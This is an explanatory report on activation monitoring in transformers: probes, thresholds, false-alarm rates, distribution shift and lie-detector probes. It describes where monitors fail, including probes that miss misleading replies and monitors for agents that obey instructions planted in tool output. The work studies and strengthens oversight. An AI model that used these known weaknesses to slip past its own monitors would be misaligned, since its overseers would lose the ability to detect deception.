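# Are concepts inside transformers separable and stable enough to monitor while the model runs?

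## What does it mean to monitor a concept inside a running transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every current large language model. As it processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. Some patterns in those numbers vary with things a person could name, such as whether a statement is false, the mood of a review, or whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Activation monitoring means measuring such a pattern while the model runs. An operator might only record the measurement, or might use it to stop a reply or change the computation itself.

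All of this assumes that the pattern represents the concept and not something mixed in with it, and that it will still represent the concept later, on untested inputs.

### From text to activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each one. That vector then goes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that after any layer the vector is a running sum:

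*vector after layer n = the token's starting vector + all attention outputs up to layer n + all MLP outputs up to layer n*

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is an activation. An activation holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. Because attention carries information between tokens, the activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt, and some monitors read only that activation.

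The individual numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's weight matrices to match, and get identical behaviour. So researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers, rather than for a single number that stands for a concept.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, argues that although the stream is a sum, concepts need not sit in it as separate items that one can read off or add to. If someone adds a vector at layer 10, the MLP blocks and normalisation steps of every later layer transform the result non-linearly, so the final output need not shift in any simple way. Using directions to read or add concepts often works in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments on the directions rather than from the architecture.

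### Finding a direction and scoring it

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch) states this idea formally and connects it to both measuring a concept with a probe and controlling the model by intervening on its activations. People often conflate the two when they talk about "finding the truth direction".

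The simplest way to get a direction for a concept is the difference of means. We run the model on texts with the concept and texts without it, save the activations at one layer, average each group, and subtract the "without" average from the "with" average. Suppose the concept is falsehood and a toy model's activations have three numbers. Two false statements give the activations (4, 1, 2) and (6, 3, 2), which average to (5, 2, 2). Two true statements give (1, 0, 2) and (3, 2, 2), which average to (2, 1, 2). Subtracting gives the direction (3, 1, 0).

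The monitor scores an activation by taking its dot product with the direction, which means multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products. The activation (4, 1, 2) scores 4×3 + 1×1 + 2×0 = 13. The two group averages score 17 and 7, so a natural threshold is 12, halfway between them. A new statement with the activation (5, 0, 7) scores 15, which is above the threshold, so the monitor marks it as false.

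A linear probe also scores an activation by a weighted sum, but training chooses the weights, usually by logistic regression, so as to separate the labelled examples as well as possible. On the toy data it heads for the direction (1, −1, 0):

| Activation | Statement | Score, difference of means (3, 1, 0) | Score, trained probe (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 2) | false | 13 | 3 |
| (6, 3, 2) | false | 21 | 3 |
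| (1, 0, 2) | true | 3 | 1 |
| (3, 2, 2) | true | 11 | 1 |

The probe's scores vary much less within each group. The first two numbers rise together within a group for some reason unrelated to falsehood, and subtracting one from the other cancels that variation. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes the same effect. When a second feature is not quite perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from that feature, while the difference of means does not.

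Whether the tilt helps depends on future inputs. A true statement with the activation (6, 5, 2) has a lot of the unrelated variation. The difference of means scores it 23 and wrongly flags it as false, while the probe scores it 1 and correctly does not flag it. Now suppose that false statements from a new source have a second number three higher than usual, say (5, 5, 2). The difference of means scores this activation 20 and still flags it, but the probe scores it 0, below its threshold of 2, and does not flag it.

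Measurements on real models roughly fit this picture. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, where 0.5 is chance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models and tested them on held-out examples from the same datasets. Directions that corrected for within-group variation reached 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference of means. Marks and Tegmark tested on datasets other than the one used for fitting and found that, in the larger LLaMA-2 models, the difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression. The kind of test may not fully explain the different results, because the models and texts also differed.

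Monitoring a concept also requires choosing which token positions and layers to read. Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt with a false statement about Chicago, and swapped in, one position and layer at a time, activations from a run in which "Toronto" made the statement true. Swaps at the end of the statement and at its closing punctuation were among those that moved the answer towards TRUE, and they then looked for a truth direction there. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how well a difference of means separated seven concepts at each layer of 35 models, and often found several peaks rather than one best layer. Henry is an independent researcher whose revised paper retracts some claims of its first version, so the finding needs support from other work.

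A monitor that scores every token must combine those scores into one number for the whole input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that averaging the scores can hide a short harmful passage in a long harmless prompt. Some of the paper's probes use the highest token score instead.

The practical advantage of monitoring activations instead of text is lower cost. The model already computes its activations in the course of its ordinary work, so the only added expense is running a small probe, whereas having a second language model read every exchange can double the cost. The activations contain no extra information, because they are the result of a fixed calculation on the input. Gao (2026) concludes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an observer with unlimited computing power, given everything that went into the calculation,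 could predict just as well without them.

### Logging, alarms and steering

Logging is the least demanding use of a monitor. The operator stores a score with each reply and later compares weekly averages or sends the highest-scoring conversations to a reviewer. This requires no threshold, and random errors in single readings largely cancel over many readings. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if long conversations score higher merely because they are long, a month with longer conversations will appear to contain more deception.

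To raise an alarm from a score, someone has to set a threshold before the inputs arrive. Kramár and colleagues monitor for prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, and a score above their threshold can trigger a mitigation in place of the normal reply. They chose the threshold on data separate from the training and test sets, minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. They also tried using two thresholds. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to a slower language-model judge.

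A high AUROC is weak evidence that a probe works well at any particular threshold, because it averages over all thresholds, including those that produce too many false alarms for an operator to handle. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, tested a probe for falsification on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model replayed transcripts of Gemini agents. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

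The operator must also specify the unit over which a false alarm rate is measured, such as a single reading or a whole task. Gao calculates that if each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a harmless task involves ten independent readings, about 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%, one needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. With fewer, there is more than a 5% chance (0.95 multiplied by itself once per case) that none of them fell among the top-scoring 5%. A threshold that meets the false alarm limit may still catch nothing. One monitor that Gao tested, which predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at the 5% threshold, detected none of the 38 cases in which an agent obeyed.

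Unlike monitoring, steering changes the activation as the model runs, most simply by adding a multiple of a concept vector. In the toy model, adding (3, 1, 0) to the average true activation, (2, 1, 2), gives (5, 2, 2), the average false activation. Adding the probe's direction instead gives (3, 0, 2). The probe scores this activation at 3, the same as a false statement, but it resembles none of the false statements in the data, and the difference of means scores it at 9, on the "true" side. Steering can therefore change a probe's score without changing the concept the probe is supposed to measure.

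Steering requires a direction that has a causal effect on what the model does, and accurate detection does not show that a direction has one. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe changed the model's margin in favour of true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference-of-means direction did.

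Some methods both read an activation and change it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes activation capping, which uses a direction that tracks how closely a model is acting as its default assistant character. When the reading along that direction drops below a preset floor, the method raises it to the floor; otherwise it leaves the activation alone. This requires both a sound threshold and a direction that causally affects the model's behavior.

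### Decomposable and stable relative to what?

Activations are separable with respect to a named set of concepts if one can read or change each concept with little effect on the others. In the earlier example, the direction for falsehood was (3, 1, 0). If formal language adds (0, 0, 1) to an activation, the falsehood score doesn't change, because the dot product of the two vectors is zero. If emotional language adds (1, 1, 0), the score rises by 4. Falsehood is therefore separable from formality but not from emotion, and a researcher who tested only formality would miss the overlap with emotion. Such overlaps become harder to avoid as a model represents more concepts in a limited number of dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition.

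The concept also needs a precise definition. Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to whether a plain factual statement is correct, and exclude both deception and wrong answers given on request. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on how neural networks compute, lists the need for well-defined concepts and carefully chosen data as an unsolved difficulty with probes.

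Stability is relative to a specific change, such as a new topic, a later point in the conversation or a retrained model, and it comes in degrees. Adding the emotional vector (1, 1, 0) to all four toy activations changes their scores to 17, 25, 7 and 15. Their order stays the same, so a log that only ranks conversations would be unaffected. But the second true statement's score rises from 11 to 15, which is above the threshold of 12 and would trigger an alarm. Switching languages is a real example of such a change. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors for activation capping, calibrated on English in the model Qwen3-32B, did not transfer to other languages.

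### A full inventory or a few good readings

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compares a deception probe to a car's "check engine" light. A driver can rely on the light without a parts list for the engine. Similarly, monitoring one concept takes a direction, a threshold if the monitor is to raise an alarm, and tests of whatever else is likely to change the score in that application. Nobody has to identify the model's other concepts, and the monitored concept can have more than one direction. Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried information about deception, depending on the model. A monitor can use just one of them, but someone who wanted to remove deception from the model would have to deal with the others too.

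Concepts could be separable and stable enough to monitor in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, a model's activations break down into a general inventory of concepts, and people can reuse the reading for each concept across tasks, inputs and perhaps versions of the model. Work on sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from activations, is partly a search for such an inventory. In the weak sense, a developer can validate a few readings for one model, one kind of input and one use, as Google DeepMind tried to do for cyber-misuse in Gemini.

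Success at the weak form does not establish the strong one. Ten probes that each passed their own tests may still interfere with one another, or fail on an eleventh kind of input. A well-tested alarm would also still work if the general inventory failed. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) support the narrower aim in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. A single probe for all deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception would have improved it by 0.108. They picked the best probes after seeing the results, which inflates the larger figure, though their tests on synthetic data suggest it is achievable when the type is known in advance. They advise organisations to decide which type of deception they are worried about and build a probe for that.

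## Why do good test results not show that a reading will hold in operation?

Developers usually test a probe on examples they held back when fitting it. They might collect 1,000 labelled prompts, fit the probe on 800 chosen at random, and measure its accuracy on the other 200. A good result is evidence that the probe will be accurate on future prompts of the same kind, mixed in the same proportions. Once the monitor is in use, though, people send longer conversations, new topics, and attacks that nobody thought of when collecting the examples, and applying the test result to those inputs is an extrapolation.

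A classifier that scores well on test data can fail badly on data from other sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of several models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-back prompts from the same datasets, but fell to between 0% and 43% on malicious prompts from two other datasets. One classifier for Gemma-3-27B went from 99.4% to 0.0%, missing every malicious prompt in the new set. Each classifier was trained on only one collection of malicious prompts, so a broader mix might have done better, but no one could have detected the problem from the original scores.

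### What a test score guarantees

With enough random test examples, the measured error is close to the error on future inputs from the same source. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that this guarantee no longer applies when the inputs come from a different source. What remains is a weaker bound, due to Shai Ben-David and colleagues:

*error in operation ≤ error on test inputs + ½ × divergence + joint error*

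Two probes of the same type may disagree more or less often in operation than on test inputs. Half the divergence is the largest such change for any pair. The joint error is the lowest total any single probe could achieve when its error rates on test inputs and in operation are added together.

Suppose two probes agree on every test input but disagree on 40% of inputs in operation. Half the divergence is then at least 0.4, so for a probe with a test error of 2%, the upper bound on its error in operation is at least 42%, which rules out very little. Whenever the probes disagree, one of them is wrong, so at least one must be wrong on 20% or more of the operational inputs.

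Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs, but estimating the joint error usually requires some labelled examples from operation, which they lack before deployment. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that if the joint error is large, no single classifier does well on both kinds of input, and better training on the original examples won't help.

### How probes can agree on the test and diverge later

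Suppose that the first number in a toy activation rises when a statement is false, and the second rises when the model disobeys an instruction. Every training example is either a true statement that follows instructions or a false one that breaks them. Three probes use different weights:

| Activation | Situation | Weights (1, 0), threshold 2 | Weights (0, 1), threshold 2 | Weights (1, 1), threshold 4 |
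|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | true, obeys (in training data) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | false, disobeys (in training data) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 0) | false, obeys (new) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 4) | true, disobeys (new) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

All three probes classify the training data perfectly, and would do the same on any number of held-back examples of the same kind. When a user asks for a false answer and the model gives one, the probe with weights (1, 0) flags the answer and the probe with weights (0, 1) doesn't. Logistic regression would produce the weights (1, 1), because nothing in the data favours either number, and both new cases would then score exactly at its threshold.

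D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification, meaning that a training procedure could return many different predictors with equally good test results. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they found that changing an arbitrary choice such as the random seed left test performance the same but changed behaviour on specially designed inputs. They distinguish underspecification from cases in which a misleading cue improves the test score. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and an image classifier that uses the ink will outperform one that ignores it, but will lose that advantage on unmarked skin.

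Lie detectors can respond to whether the model obeyed an instruction as well as to whether it lied. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes from earlier work. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets, which broke the instruction, while a wrong answer came in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes ranked the answers worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.03 to 0.39. The exception scored 0.956 on this test but did far worse than chance on others.

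In the same paper, models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. One probe, which reads the activations after asking the model "Did you lie?", scored 0.901 when true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed the character's prompt. It scored 0.328 when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. The paper defines a lie as a contradiction of what the default assistant would say, so a probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails by that definition, though it might work under another. Von Klinski and colleagues then fitted a new probe with added examples in which the model was told to give the wrong answer, and it scored 0.976 on the harder test, where both kinds of answer follow the character's prompt.

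### Construct validity

A measurement has construct validity if it tracks the concept it is named after and not something that merely accompanies it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined this for probes meant to read a model's beliefs. They trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using activations from LLaMA-30B. The probes were 81–83% accurate on statements about scientific facts, a subject absent from the training data, but 37–41% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions only to 53–60%.

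Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training would probably repair a failure on negation. Their deeper objection is that people can only label statements whose truth is clear to them. On such statements, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "commonly believed", "easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists". A probe for any of these properties would pass the test, but it could give wrong answers on the disputed or unknown claims for which people would most want a lie detector.

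Dropping the labels doesn't solve this. Contrast-consistent search looks for a reading that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann tried it and got 50–57% accuracy, with probes that had mostly learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation. This consistency can't single out truth, because the probabilities that a claim is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1.

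Even an accurate probe may not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or trade on them. In the same way, a probe might extract information that the model never uses. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore set three criteria besides accuracy for calling a representation belief-like: it should be logically coherent, work uniformly across subjects, and help produce the model's output. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

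A monitor can be useful even if the model ignores the information it reads, as long as the reading stays correlated with what the monitor is meant to catch. But it still matters whether the monitor's label matches what it detects. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead without saying anything false, so even a perfect detector of false statements would miss those replies. After seeing factuality readings reverse between turns, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, urged caution about construct validity, because a reading's meaning may not stay fixed.

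### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this, using probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. There is no grammar to find in such labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

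*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. Its selectivity was therefore higher, at 26.0 points, though it still memorised a good deal. Low selectivity suggests that a probe could have learned the task with little help from the way the model organises grammar.

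However, control scores reflect more than memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike language because it gives "love" only one label, while in real text the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompting method that looked unselective because it got 74.48% on a control task, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that activations may already contain information that helps with random labels.

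Probes that score whole prompts need a control suited to the likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from different positions in a model's step-by-step reasoning, where success is more common at early positions. To check that the probes weren't just reading position, the paper shuffles the labels among activations at the same position and refits the probes. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC. Such a result rules out memorising and one shortcut, but the probe may still follow another cue that occurs with the correct labels, such as obedience when the probe is meant to detect truth.

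### Measurements that would replace the extrapolation

A developer can measure much of what they would otherwise have to assume. In the table, "context" means any kind of input for which the reading has to hold, such as a language, a topic or a conversation length.

| Measurement | Procedure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit/test matrix | Fit a probe in each context *i*, test it in each context *j*, and record the accuracy *A(i, j)* | *A(i, j)* is close to *A(j, j)*: the probe carries over | *A(j, j)* is high but *A(i, j)* is low: each context needs its own probe |
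| Cosine between directions | Refit the direction in two contexts to get *u* and *v*; compute *u·v* / (length of *u* × length of *v*) | Near 1: the contexts share a direction | Low: the direction has moved, and the matrix must show whether that matters |
| Effect of another concept | Vary only the other concept; divide the average change in score by the gap between the average scores with and without the monitored concept | Near 0: the reading is separable from that concept | Large: the reading partly measures the other concept |
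| Threshold drift | In each context, find the threshold that gives the permitted false alarm rate; subtract the original threshold | Near 0: the false alarm rate holds | Positive: too many false alarms at the old threshold. Negative: the old threshold may miss cases |
| Effect of intervention | Add the direction to activations; compare the change in behaviour with that from random vectors of equal length | Clearly larger, in the expected way: the direction affects behaviour | No larger: the direction may only accompany the concept |
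| Simple baselines | Subtract the AUROC of random directions, and of a classifier that sees only the text, from the probe's AUROC | Clear margin: the probe reads more than vocabulary | No margin: counting words would work as well |

The matrix is the most direct test, and it should include the contexts most likely to cause trouble. Kramár and colleagues single out long inputs and conversations with many turns. A low score away from the diagonal doesn't mean the model has lost the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether an answer is correct still worked when fitted and tested on the same kind of task, but often failed on other tasks, especially those with long answers. Scores can drop even on closely related data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe fitted on one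 set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 63.0 out of 100 on another set with the same model.

Cosines between directions are easy to misread. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 is far from chance, but it still means the directions are more than 70 degrees apart. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured the direction between safe and unsafe prompts in four models and in versions trained further from them. The direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of about 0.96 to 0.82), but the AUROC of the probes trained on the original models changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set. This can happen when a direction turns towards dimensions in which the activations hardly vary, because the probe's scores then hardly change.

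Measuring another concept's effect on a reading requires matched examples. In the earlier toy model, emotional language raised the falsehood score by 4, which is 0.4 of the 10-point gap between the average false and true statements. Wang and colleagues made matched examples from real prompts by replacing the harmful part and keeping the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their classifiers still marked 63–92% of the harmless versions as malicious. When the harmless prompts were reworded, the classifiers correctly passed 83–100% of them, so the reading changed much more with phrasing than with harm.

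AUROC doesn't reveal threshold drift, which therefore needs its own test. Tsatsos found that probes fitted on one set of prompts flagged 29–42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in another set, which is too many false alarms for an operator to use the probes' threshold on such traffic.

Intervening on a direction shows whether it influences the model, but a strong effect doesn't prove that the direction represents the concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B with the matching entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those entries. This could mean that the vectors work by some other mechanism, or that the dictionary entries represent the concepts poorly.

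Text-only baselines have produced mixed results. The usual baseline is a logistic regression on counts of words and short phrases. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), it reached 0.90–0.98 AUROC for toxicity and attempts to bypass safety training, where vocabulary is a strong clue. For sentiment it reached 0.83, against 0.97 for a reading of activations, because word counts are a poor guide to the meaning of phrases such as "not bad". *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a margin of only 0.01–0.08 over a text-only baseline for probes that detect a model telling users what they want to hear. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier performed much worse than the probe. The margin also depends on the test set. Tsatsos's probes outperformed the baseline by 0.15–0.20 on prompts designed so that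 alarming words appear in both classes, but by as little as 0.03 elsewhere.

Random directions provide a minimum baseline for a probe. If many of them separate the two groups of examples nearly as well as the probe does, the groups differ in so many ways that the probe's success is little evidence that it detects one particular concept. Researchers use a related control for sparse autoencoders, training them on models with random weights.

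### When true cases are rare

A reading can pass all of these tests and still produce mostly false alarms, because the things people want to monitor may be very rare. Suppose a monitor reads one million exchanges, of which 100 are true cases. It detects 94% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

- true alarms: 100 × 0.94 = 94
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are right: 94 / (94 + 9,999) = 0.9%

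A false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms and raise the share of alarms that are correct to about 9%. On a test set with equal numbers of true and harmless cases, 99% of the original monitor's alarms would be correct. That figure is higher than in operation only because the test set has a larger proportion of true cases.

For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.0094%, or 1 in 10,600. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets that rate, a developer would need to run it on roughly 32,000 independent harmless exchanges with no false alarms. Few of the test sets described so far are close to that size.

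Whether 0.9% is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. Blocking 9,999 harmless exchanges to stop 94 bad ones would be hard to justify in most products. If alarms instead trigger a slower check, the monitor sends it about 10,000 of one million exchanges and misses only six true cases. At these rates, small increases in the false-alarm rate matter a lot. If a new kind of traffic raised it from 0.1% to 1%, reviewers would have about nine times as much work.

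### Every instrument extrapolates

One could object that this standard is unfair because it would rule out every instrument. Nobody tests a thermometer on every object it will touch, and doctors use blood tests on patients who weren't in the trial.

People trust a thermometer outside its test conditions partly because they know its limits, and they may not know a probe's. A mercury thermometer stops working at about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. The equivalent for a probe is a list of the changes under which it has kept working. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for a model's mistakes in keeping track of which item belongs to whom. Without refitting, the probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models under three separate changes: new vocabulary, new filler text and more interference. With two changes at once, it kept the advantage in five of the six. These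 results support using the probe within the tested range, with less confidence about combinations of changes.

An operator can partly recalibrate a monitor without labelling any new data. If only one exchange in 10,000 is a true case, nearly all recent traffic is harmless, so the operator can reset the threshold to the score that 0.1% of recent exchanges exceed. This keeps the number of alarms under control, but it doesn't show how many true cases the monitor now misses. To measure that, the operator needs fresh, labelled true cases, which are scarce.

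Finally, most probes lack an explanation of why they work that also predicts when they will fail, as physics provides for mercury thermometers. A developer who knew which computation produced a reading, and how the model used it, could work out which inputs would disturb the reading. Testing against a list of suspected cues is a weaker substitute. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues had designed around known cues, with near-perfect scores, but scored 0.171 on the role-playing characters. They concluded that there are probably other misleading cues still to be found.

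## Do separate concepts occupy separate directions?

A monitor that scores one direction works best when that direction represents the concept and little else. Whether this is the case depends on how many concepts share a space, the angles between their directions, and whether a single direction is enough to represent a concept.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, separate two properties within the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Activations are decomposable if they split into features whose meanings don't depend on one another. They are linear if each feature also has its own direction, so that:

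*activation = strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …*

Early support came from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". But the pattern is inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

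They also argue that it makes little sense to ask whether the hypothesis is true in general. Researchers have found counterexamples, so it doesn't hold for every concept, and the weaker claim that it holds for some concepts is almost impossible to disprove because any counterexample can be dismissed as an exception. A testable claim has to name the model, layer, concept and data. Even the wording of the concept can matter. In a small transformer trained on records of Othello board games, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%.

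### A reading direction and a steering direction

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the hypothesis a precise form at the last layer. There the model takes the dot product of its final activation with a vector for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to the exponential of that product. It follows that:

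*log(probability of "queen" / probability of "king") = activation · (vector for "queen" − vector for "king")*

"King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair, meaning two outputs that differ in only one concept. If all pairs that differ only in gender, such as "man" and "woman", differ along the same direction, then the dot product of that direction with the activation gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. A direction built from word pairs is not affected by correlations between concepts in the text, whereas a probe for French could learn to respond to gender if French text were mostly about men.

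The steering direction comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that change the odds of one concept without changing the odds of others. If the activations for all such pairs differ along one direction, adding that direction makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" but doesn't affect whether the word is capitalized.

The steering direction for a concept can differ from its reading direction. The steering direction for gender must have a positive dot product with the reading direction for gender, and a dot product of zero with the reading direction of every concept that is causally separable from gender. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. For example, gender is causally separable from the choice between English and French, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all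 four combinations.

It is tempting to say that such concepts should be perpendicular, but angles depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. One could stretch all the word vectors along some axis, shrink the activations to match, and leave every probability unchanged. The angles between concepts would be different, and nothing in training favours one set over another. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Their practical version assumes that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about its gender. They measure how the numbers in the word vectors vary together across the vocabulary, and use the inverse of that covariance matrix:

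*causal inner product of r and s = r · (inverse covariance × s)*

Multiplying a reading direction by the same inverse covariance gives the steering direction, so under this inner product the two coincide.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between counterfactual pairs lined up with a shared direction much better than differences between random words did. A French–Spanish direction built only from word pairs separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. Adding the steering direction for gender after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

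These results don't cover everything a monitor needs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the method works only for binary concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. This excludes deception, because no pair of words differs only in whether the speaker is being deceptive. The theory also applies only to the last layer, whereas Lee and colleagues find that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers and report that there is no settled explanation for this.

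Researchers also dispute how much the right angles prove. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis from a sequel to this work with concepts that shouldn't be perpendicular. Joy and sadness came out roughly perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. So did categories of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and even concepts built from untrained word vectors. The inverse covariance in the inner product pushes word vectors apart, and random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) infers from near-zero inner products that languages are separable. Such inferences are weaker unless the products are clearly smaller than random directions would give. Still, related concepts such as the language pairs did overlap in Park and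 colleagues' data, so the inner product doesn't make everything perpendicular. Their steering results also don't depend on angles between concepts.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by measuring how much another concept changes a probe's score instead of comparing angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. If we double the first number in every activation, we must halve the probe's first weight to keep its scores the same. The other concept's effect on the score then also stays the same, but the cosines between directions generally change.

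### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents far more concepts than that. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit is much larger and grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In superposition, a model uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

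Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90% absence, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

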